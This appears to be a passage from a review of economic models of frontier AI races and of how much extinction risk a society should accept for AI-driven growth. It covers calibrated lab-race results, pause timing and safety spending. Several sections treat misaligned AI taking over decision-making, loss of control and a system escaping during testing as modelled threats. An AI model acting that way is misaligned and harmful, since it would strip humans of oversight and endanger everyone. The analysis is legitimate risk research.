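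| Correlation between the systems' safety | Chance that both are safe | Expected gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.064 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.112 | Both wait or both release |
| 1 | 40% | 0.160 | Both release |

In the last row, the gain exceeds the loss of 0.14, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Each then expects to earn 0.13, compared with 0.20 if both had waited. In the middle row, a firm releases early only if its rival does, because two firms that release together split the market. This halves each firm's first-period loss to 0.07, which is less than the gain of 0.112. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by "fear of missing out".

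### Releasing too late

When tests are less reliable, a firm can learn from its rival's release. How much it learns depends on how similar the systems are and how good its own test was. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and each system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm's own test finds no problem, but its rival's system then fails in public. If the test catches 90 percent of unsafe systems, the chance that the firm's own system is unsafe is 29 percent. If it catches only half of them, the chance is 67 percent. With a liability of 1, the firm would release in the first case and hold back in the second. So in this model, a rival's public failure can stop a release even if the law doesn't change.

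But if a rival's release is informative, each firm would like the other to go first. Suppose the systems are identical, so that both are safe or neither is. Tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems, the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market, and the other numbers are the same. The formulas in the paper then give firm A these payoffs:

| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases early | 0.10 | 0.04 |
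| A waits | 0.16 | 0.09 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm is tempted to wait, so each ends up with 0.09 instead of the 0.10 it would get if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

Similarity tends to worsen whichever problem the firms already have. It makes going first more valuable, because a firm with a safe system is more likely to face a safe rival. It also makes the rival's experience more informative, so there is more to gain by waiting. Which effect is larger depends on the first mover's advantage and on how dangerous the systems are. When the liability is 1 and both periods count equally, Choi and colleagues find that a 60 percent chance of being unsafe can lead to a race if the first mover keeps more than 75 percent of the market, and to insufficient entry if it keeps less. This assumes that the firms choose the better equilibrium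 when there are two. When the chance of being unsafe is above 73 percent, neither firm releases early, which also maximizes their joint profit. Danger restrains firms in this model because each pays for its own failures.

Waiting for a rival's results makes sense only if the waiting firm would survive the rival's accident. If one unsafe release can destroy both firms, the second learns nothing useful from the first. The argument about insufficient entry therefore applies to ordinary AI failures and gives little reason to hurry the release of a system that might cause a catastrophe.

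### What coordination would leave unsolved

If the two firms chose their release dates together to maximize their joint profits, they would avoid both problems. They would still ignore any harm they don't pay for, and any benefit that goes to their customers. Choi and colleagues show that private and social incentives match when

liability = harm to society / (1 + benefit to consumers),

with everything measured relative to the firm's profit from a safe system.

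Suppose a safe system gives consumers 3 for every 1 of profit, an unsafe system does 20 of harm, and there is a single chance to release and no way to test. Society would then want a release only if the chance of the system being unsafe were below 17 percent. A liability of 5 would give the firm the same threshold. A firm that had to pay for the full harm of 20 would release only below 5 percent, which is too cautious, because the firm would bear all the harm but collect only a quarter of the benefit. With a liability of 2, the firm would release at anything below 33 percent. Two firms facing that liability could coordinate perfectly and still agree to release a system with a 25 percent chance of being unsafe.

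## How much risk a whole society should accept for growth

Judging whether labs race too hard requires comparing the risk they take with the right amount. Economists estimate that amount by imagining a social planner, a single decision-maker who has no rivals and weighs everyone's gains and losses. The planner would still accept some danger, because new technology makes people richer and may help them live longer. The highest acceptable chance of extinction ranges from almost zero to more than 90 percent, depending on the assumptions. Economists also disagree about whether slowing down is safer.

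### Trading growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. The planner decides how many years to use it. (To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher income forever.) The planner keeps going as long as

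value of a year of life / a year's consumption < growth rate / yearly risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption per person is around $40,000, a ratio of about 6. The planner starts using the AI because this ratio is below 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, and the planner stops when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, utility and the left side of the condition both equal 6 + ln c. The left side reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction by then is 33 percent.

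Relative risk aversion measures how sharply the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, and if it is 2, utility becomes 7 − 1/c. The first doubling of consumption then adds 0.5 to utility, the next adds only 0.25, and utility never rises above 7. The left side becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer, so the planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction.

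If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side is only 5 and the planner never starts using AI, even under logarithmic utility. Jones says both risk figures are made up, so the choice between using AI for 40 years and never using it depends on a guess.

Jones also points out that rich and poor people would choose differently. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, this person would want to use the AI for about five years, while the average person would refuse it.

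### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Adopting the AI either kills everyone immediately, with some probability, or raises growth permanently. The table shows the highest probability of extinction the planner would accept.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
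|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle row is easy to check. The planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, 1 percent for impatience and 1 percent because that share of people die each year. Utility of 7 forever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Actual utility is lower by 1/c, where c is consumption, so the gap shrinks as people get richer. With ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, the gap reduces the total by 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so the future without AI is worth 325. With growth of 10 percent, the reduction is about 8, so the future is worth 342. The planner therefore accepts a risk of at most 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. The planner would accept little more risk even for infinite wealth, because it raises the value only to 350.

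Longer lives are worth much more than extra growth because this ceiling doesn't limit their value. If AI also halves the death rate, the planner discounts at 1.5 percent and the future is worth 458. Without any extra growth, it would still be worth 438, and the planner would accept a 26 percent risk.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a $1 billion race between two firms carries at least about a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe. A planner with a risk aversion of 2 would reject that risk if success brought only wealth, but would accept it if success also doubled life expectancy.

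However, that comparison assumes that the death rate never falls without the AI, and the case for taking a large risk to live longer depends heavily on this assumption. If medicine safely achieved the same halving 20 years later, with ordinary growth throughout, the future without AI would be worth about 402, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 29 to 12 percent.

### When the planner would rather not build it

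Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that it would take over decision-making and that people could never regain control. In the good case, its goals match human flourishing and it makes everyone rich. In the bad cases, people die out immediately or later, for example once the AI acquires a new capability.

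They find that the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk of extinction and, if the risk can't be brought to zero, would often prefer not to build the technology at all. That preference reverses only when utility is unbounded, as with logarithmic utility, because the gain from enormous wealth can then outweigh the risk of extinction, though the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

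Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of the risk of extinction from AI that range from 0 to almost 100 percent. Among the more moderate ones, the forecasting site Metaculus gives about 8 percent by 2100 and the philosopher Toby Ord about 10 percent. In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2 and no improvement in mortality, society should accept a risk of at most 7.1 percent even for infinite wealth, so both estimates are too high.

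A planner who discounts the future would consider a later extinction less bad. If the AI made people infinitely rich but might kill them all after 50 years, the highest acceptable risk would rise to about 19 percent. A planner who valued every generation equally would care much less about the delay.

The assumption that AI takes over for good matters a lot here. If people could build a very capable system and still switch it off, they would not have to decide everything in advance. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition would push companies and armies to hand over control anyway. But the planner faces no competition, so it might build the technology and keep people in charge.

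### When to go ahead

Jones lets the planner either adopt the AI now or never adopt it, although he notes that it may be better to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added the option to pause to Jones's analysis. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing is the best choice for some parameter values.

A pause has a drawback for people now alive, whose interests Bostrom (2026) studies, because some of them will die before it ends. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) credits Bostrom and Binder (2021) with a condition that compares the safety gained from a pause with the danger people face during it.

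In an invented example where the danger is ordinary death, a person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year and so expects to live another 100 years. This ignores aging, as Jones does. A successful AI would double that expectation to 200 years. Launching it carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, but safety research lowers this risk over time.

If the person waits a year, they have a 1 percent chance of missing a technology that offers 160 more years on average. That is an expected loss of 1.6 years, but they also live through the year of waiting, so the net loss is 0.6 years. Each percentage point of risk removed is worth 2 years, so waiting is worthwhile at first if it cuts the risk by more than 0.3 percentage points a year.

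The next table shows how long two people would want to wait. The older one has a 5 percent chance of dying each year, which the AI would also halve.

| Time for the launch risk to halve | Younger person's wait (risk at launch) | Older person's wait (risk at launch) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years (0.7%) | 2.6 years (3%) |
| 5 years | 13 years (3%) | 3 years (13%) |
| 20 years | 17 years (11%) | None (20%) |
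| 50 years | None (20%) | None (20%) |

Slower safety progress can justify a longer wait, but only up to a point. The younger person waits longer when the risk halves every 20 years than when it halves every 5, but chooses not to wait when it halves only every 50. The older person has less time left and accepts more risk. So even people who care only about themselves and agree on all the facts can disagree about a pause.

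The value of a pause depends on its timing as well as its length. Gan notes that a later pause can be worth more than an early one in Bostrom's multiphase model, and uses this as a reason to study safety research that gets more productive as AI improves. If researchers learn much more from a nearly dangerous system than from a primitive one, it makes sense to do most of the waiting later. But by then a lab may already have taken some of the risks the pause was supposed to reduce.

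### How much to spend on safety

The planner can also pay to make the technology safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

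US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person. To turn this into a spending level, Jones also needs to know how well the spending works:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of this risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
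| Part of that share removed by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Time until the danger strikes | 10 years | 5–20 years |

The baseline in the March 2025 draft sets risk aversion at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under those assumptions, the best spending level is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from ranges of values, the best level averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them.

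These figures seem much too high given Jones's own inputs. After adjusting for age and discounting, a life ten years from now is worth about 122 years of consumption, so eliminating the removable half percentage point of risk is worth about 0.6 years of consumption. Spending 15.8 percent for ten years would remove only two thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 years of consumption, but would cost about 1.6 years, roughly four times as much. The formula counts the effect of ten years of spending but seems to count only one year of its cost.

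When the cost covers all ten years, the best spending level is zero at the baseline risk of 1 percent, 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so anyone who believes those estimates can still justify very large spending. If Jones counts one future generation as large as today's population, with each life worth twice the baseline value, the best level rises from zero to about 5 percent of GDP, even at a risk of 1 percent and with the full ten-year cost included.

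A baseline of zero also doesn't mean that current spending is high enough. Jones assumes that the first dollars do little good, since even a full year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk. If spending 0.1 percent of GDP a year for ten years instead removed a tenth of that risk, it would cost 1 percent of a year's consumption and be worth 6 percent. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly 0.0001 percent of world output. That estimate leaves out a lot of relevant work, but it is far below 0.1 percent.

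### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Jones compares a risky AI with a safe world that continues without it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider that the world may already be dangerous, for instance because of nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from having a given level of technology, stopping there keeps the hazard rate above zero forever, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Humanity can survive in the long run only if it eventually reaches a much safer state. Faster growth would get it there sooner, leaving less time for a catastrophe on the way.

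But why would more advanced technology be safer? Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that richer people buy more safety. Their planner gives up part of what the economy could produce in order to reduce the danger. In their simulation, the hazard rate is proportional to

A × x²,

where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of potential output that people consume. If technology doubles and people consume no more than before, x falls by half. The hazard rate changes by a factor of 2 × ¼, so it also falls by half.

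At first the planner spends nothing on safety because people are poor and value extra consumption highly, and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so the planner starts to restrict dangerous technology and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found the same pattern in models of pollution.

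In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, with a risk aversion of 1.5 and a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year today, the hazard peaks in about 25 years and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people skip a decade of danger. Some of the inputs were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent figure is illustrative rather than a forecast.

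The argument holds only if risk aversion is above 1. At 1 or below, people want extra consumption so much that the planner reduces the danger too slowly, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Below 1, faster growth can make the expected date of catastrophe earlier.

It also assumes that safety keeps up when technology speeds up. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, protection improves on a fixed schedule whatever happens to technology. If technology grows slowly enough, humanity has some chance of surviving forever, but if it grows too fast, that chance falls to zero. Accelerating AI capabilities without accelerating safety work would be much closer to this example than to their main case. In *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture at the University of Tasmania, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh argues that markets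 produce this imbalance because protection is a public good and much of its benefit goes to future generations.

When danger comes from having a technology (state hazard), faster growth can help by shortening the time a society is exposed to it. Growth doesn't have this benefit when the danger comes from building new technology (step hazard), and it does harm if speed makes each step riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of acceleration is then ambiguous, though safety policy makes it more likely to help.

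In the abstract of their revised paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the more limited claim that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Under that claim, growth could still be too fast.

This argument is hard to apply to AI mainly because it assumes a planner who adjusts safety policy immediately, whereas governments can take years to pass a law, and AI could change a great deal in that time. Companies in a race also ignore most of the damage they might do to others, so making them richer won't necessarily make them buy much more safety. Although the argument gives good reason to doubt that stopping all technology would be safe, it only weakly supports speeding up frontier AI.

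### Learning before adopting widely

Society can learn something before it is too late if the disaster is less final. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that every sector could adopt, such as generative AI. It may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, in which case some of the sectors already using it won't be able to switch back. They will keep doing damage, and more of it the more capable the technology is.

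Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none will happen. The planner therefore adopts the technology first where it would do the least damage, and waits elsewhere. A sector that adopts gains output now but risks getting stuck. Adoption is worthwhile when

output gained now > chance of a disaster now × chance of getting stuck × loss from being stuck.

The loss from being stuck includes all future damage and the future output from the old technology that the sector gives up. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the disaster has a 10 percent chance of striking in any year, and an affected sector has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck. The new technology starts out 25 percent better than the old one, which improves by 1 percent a year, and the planner discounts at 5 percent. Damage after a disaster ranges evenly across sectors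 from 1 to 6 times the new technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula then gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened yet:

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 3% a year | 4% a year | 4.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 16% | 9% |
| 15 | 56% | 35% | 19% |
| 20 | 100% | 66% | 36% |

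Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as the planner becomes more confident. More surprisingly, it is slower when the technology improves faster, because the damage after a disaster would also grow faster. Faster improvement also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of it. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption approaches zero.

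This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefits once a disaster has happened. Otherwise, the planner would want to keep using the technology. Even with large damage, a higher growth rate briefly speeds up adoption in some cases, because it widens the new technology's lead over the old one.

Acemoglu and Lensman also make learning unusually easy by assuming that society finds out about the harm at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If society could learn only by using the technology, there would be more reason to try it early, preferably where people can undo the damage. If the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, several years without harm from weaker systems are little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

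In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

A single rule for every sector generally can't fix this. Suppose one sector gains 10 from the technology and does 2 of damage, while another gains 12 and does 20. A uniform tax has to exceed 12 to stop the second sector, which would also stop the first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that sector-specific taxes can achieve the best outcome. If these aren't possible, the government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough. Sector-specific rules work better for uses of AI than for its development, since a system that escapes during a test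 can do damage in any sector.

### Curvature, discounting and future people

Higher risk aversion leads to opposite advice in two of these models. In Jones's model, it makes the planner give up AI at a lower level of risk, while in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, it lets humanity survive and strengthens the case for growth. In both, higher risk aversion means that rich people value safety more relative to further consumption. The advice differs because Jones's planner can get safety only by giving up AI, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's can pay for it out of future growth. How much risk to accept therefore depends largely on whether society can buy enough safety while AI is advancing.

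Economists often use values above 1, based partly on how people respond to ordinary changes in income and risk. This is reasonable, but nobody has observed how people value consumption when they are 55 times richer than Americans are today. The logarithmic planner's willingness to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction depends on a guess about how people that rich would value consumption.

Discounting can matter just as much. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than everyone alive today put together. Placing more weight on the future makes extinction worse, but it also makes permanent improvements more valuable. If AI brings infinite wealth and risk aversion is 2, lowering the discount rate in Jones's model cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable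 risk from 30 to 91 percent.

The 91 percent limit is hard to take seriously as a guide to policy, because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. The limit is 50 percent in his other example, where the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. That is still very high, and both figures assume that people can't get longer lives any other way.

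The last disagreement is about people who don't exist yet. In Jones's model, a disaster that is certain to kill 10 percent of people is as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people would think the second is worse, because after the first, survivors can rebuild and have children. Leigh explains the two philosophical views behind this disagreement. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who is alive. On the total view, the loss from extinction also includes the value of all the good lives that would have followed.

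The total view usually favors waiting. In the timing example, where the risk halved every five years, the younger person stopped waiting after 13 years because they might die first. A planner who also counted many future generations would wait longer, because ordinary deaths during the delay would matter less compared with the risk of losing everyone who might come later. That changes if the world faces another extinction risk while it waits and the new technology would end that risk.

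## A calibrated three-lab race and the risk estimates behind it

Most of the race models so far have used illustrative numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan) fits a race between three labs to a published scenario and estimates how much safer various policies would make it. This is a single-author working paper from November 2026, and its most important inputs are guesses, so it is more useful for comparing the forces behind a race than for predicting how one would end.

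### How a lab divides its compute

Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The race begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Gan calls this interval the takeoff period. At full speed, it lasts 18 months, and labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research.

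Cutting research delays the end by less than one might expect. A lab's total compute doubles every six months whatever it does, and quadrupling the compute in research only doubles its speed. If a lab puts x percent of its compute into capability research, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x).

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22 months. To make it last 69 months, a lab would have to cut the share to 0.06 percent, which is close to stopping research.

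The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, or a similar failure, that destroys the value of every lab. Its probability at full speed is 75 percent. State hazard and step hazard contribute equally, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects all later systems, and a year of it at the 5 percent share cuts their hazard by 64 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

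### What a month of delay is worth

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. At full speed, the extra month of safety research removes about 0.11, but longer exposure to dangerous systems adds back about 0.026. V is therefore 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. If safety research achieved nothing, V would be negative because delay would only add danger.

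A lab that delays alone also falls behind the others. Each lab keeps some value if there is no catastrophe, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. If the three labs are level, each has a one-third chance of winning, while a lab that is a year ahead of the other two has a 55 percent chance. Finishing a month late lowers a lab's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 2.5 percent. Discounting over that month takes off another 0.25 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

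On the other side, each lab creates only a third of the danger, so delaying alone removes a third of 8.3 percent, which is also about 2.75 percent. The gain and the loss balance, so none of the three labs wants to change its speed. In general, the labs stop speeding up or slowing down when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ is how much each month of lead raises a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the labs' combined value, which is one half in this case. The right side is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

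Now suppose that a common rule sets one research share for all three labs, chosen to maximize their joint value. No lab gains or loses ground, and the rule takes all of the danger into account. The condition becomes

V = r,

so the labs keep slowing until another month would remove only 0.25 percent. The next table compares the two cases with two others, in which Gan removes one cause of racing at a time.

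| Case | Value of a month at which labs stop slowing | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it creates, but still competes for the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

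The last row requires more than four extra years in which no outside rival catches up. If a common rule can delay the end by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

### Which force does more

The contest and the hazard externality both make labs race, and how much each contributes depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, so the contest seems to account for 91 percent of the gap. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then cuts only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

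The order matters because the forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of its own danger behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including the better odds of winning. Removing either force therefore weakens the effect of the other. Removing the hazard externality alone cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than half, although the 91 percent figure on its own would make that externality look almost irrelevant.

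### More labs, or one careful lab

With two labs instead of three, each puts only 11 percent of its compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53 percent. With four or five labs, each puts all its compute into research except the 5 percent for safety, and the chance rises to 81 percent. Each added lab brings its own compute, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model share a fixed pool.

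These figures assume that, at a given research share, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many labs it has. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the labs' incentive to race is strongest with three labs and slightly weaker with four or five. The total danger still rises with each added lab, at least up to five, the most Gan tested.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule:

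| Research share of the restrained lab or labs | Rivals' share if one lab holds back | Chance of catastrophe if one lab holds back | Chance of catastrophe if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab, which now adds almost no danger. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would have been 61 percent, so their response lowers it by only four more percentage points.

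Even that response isn't guaranteed. When one lab drops back, each rival has a better chance at the prize, which can make a small further lead more or less valuable to it. Gan finds that rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is less. The baseline sets the ratio at exactly three, so rivals don't respond.

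### Publishing everything

More surprisingly, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without any rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear, and so would the hazard externality. In an ordinary race, a lab that works faster gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but counts only a third of the danger. If findings were shared, its work would move every lab's finish date by a third as much as it moves its own in an ordinary race, so the lab would also get only a third of the benefit.

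Gan describes this as an ideal that real publication would not reach. A lab that delayed publication would keep a lead during the delay, labs would hide some of their research, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

Publication could also help people who want to do harm. The model leaves this out because its catastrophe comes from AI pursuing the wrong goals. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, expects most of the threat to come from poorly safeguarded models and from open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. He explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that open-weight models are hard to safeguard at all. Labs could publish their findings without releasing the models, but detailed findings would help others build similar ones.

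### More safety work, and the White House accord

Gan also tests requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Labs respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers. Under a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent with the same safety share.

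The faster race explains only part of the remaining danger, because the chance of catastrophe would still be about 46 percent if the labs had kept research at 50 percent. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so a fivefold increase in safety compute makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. Racing harder cancels about a quarter of the improvement, whereas in the one-shot speed game it cancelled all of it.

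Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from racing as before. If audits led to more safety work, they would reduce the danger by amounts like those above. If they instead made safety research more productive, labs would speed up, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Making the accord law would not change this, because each lab could still choose its speed.

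This conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan built the model. Each lab chooses one research share at the start and keeps it, so it can't respond to what an audit reveals about a rival. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could sustain a slower pace because each saw and matched the other's speed. Audits might therefore help if they showed labs how fast their rivals were moving, although the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. An auditor might also stop a dangerous training run, a possibility Gan's model doesn't include.

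### A year of delay, used differently

The 47 percent figure for a one-year delay probably understates what a year could achieve. It comes from a rule that holds safety research at 5 percent and gives the freed compute to customers. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the same calibration but lets the lab spend the time on safety. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path with one eighth of its compute instead of half and put the rest into safety.

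The lab finishes on the same date as under the one-year common rule, but the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 47 percent. That holds even if safety research is only about 70 percent as productive as in the baseline. Customers get no service for the first two years, but because compute grows so fast, those years account for only 13 percent of the value of five years' service.

Whether the result is realistic depends on whether safety research done with early systems would still protect people from much stronger ones. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would rather have the extra time from a pause late in the takeoff, when more capable AI could help with the safety work. Gan also finds that the plan needs more productive research if early lessons lose their value. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research, with early or late systems,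 reduces the chance of catastrophe.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an AI Futures Project blog post on how the US government could slow AI development. The post attributes the figures to imagined risk assessors and gives them "for the sake of example". It says its authors are highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to make AI safe, and that they spent most of a week on the proposals. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo heads the group, which advocates a temporary US–Chinese pause on frontier research, according to Semafor's *View*.

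A fourth number from the same example sets the productivity of safety research in the model. The AI Futures Project suggests that government limits on each company's risk could cut the chance of catastrophe to around 40 percent. Gan treats that figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to achieve it. But the 40 percent was a guess about a different policy, which would also encourage safer designs and tighter internal controls.

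The racing speed is an input as well. Gan assumes that labs put 50 percent of their compute into research, then chooses κ to make that an equilibrium. The model therefore calculates how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for labs to choose an 18-month race, rather than predicting that they would choose it. If the reward for a lead were half as strong, labs would put 8 percent into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, they would race at the maximum speed. There is no data from real AI markets to determine which reward strength is closest to reality.

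The results also change with the assumed danger. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Value of a month when labs race | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| How much of the gap the contest explains if Gan removes it before the hazard externality | 91% | 69% |
| How much it explains if Gan removes it afterwards | 39% | 20% |
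| Average of those two figures | 65% | 44% |

A common rule still helps a lot, but the hazard externality now explains more of the gap than competition for the prize does. So the claim that this competition is the main problem depends on believing that AI is extremely dangerous.

Gan can't make the model fit for some inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past 50 percent research, even with no prize for speed. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, slowing down means spending longer with very dangerous systems, so a lab whose rivals use 50 percent would do better by almost stopping or by going at full speed than by matching them. The fit also fails if a 12-month pause would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent, or if state hazard makes up more than about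 79 percent of the danger.

These cases are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months. Labs can still race when the fit fails. If κ keeps its baseline value and the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months, labs race at the maximum speed, and removing the contest first still closes 91 percent of the gap. The direction of the main results is much more robust than the particular numbers.

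Another weakness is that labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race, which is why they put 95 percent of their compute into research. A real company with bills to pay would struggle to do that. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all of its output. The arrival dates and the racing condition are easy to verify by hand, but the catastrophe probabilities require the full calculation.

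### What experts think the risk is

The AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure matches one that Gan cites from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent. These estimates come from small, self-selected groups, so it makes sense to check them against larger surveys.

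The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer in the latest round was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The median had been 5 percent a year earlier. When the survey's three versions of the question are combined, about half of the researchers gave at least 10 percent and a quarter at least 25 percent. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the recent progress.

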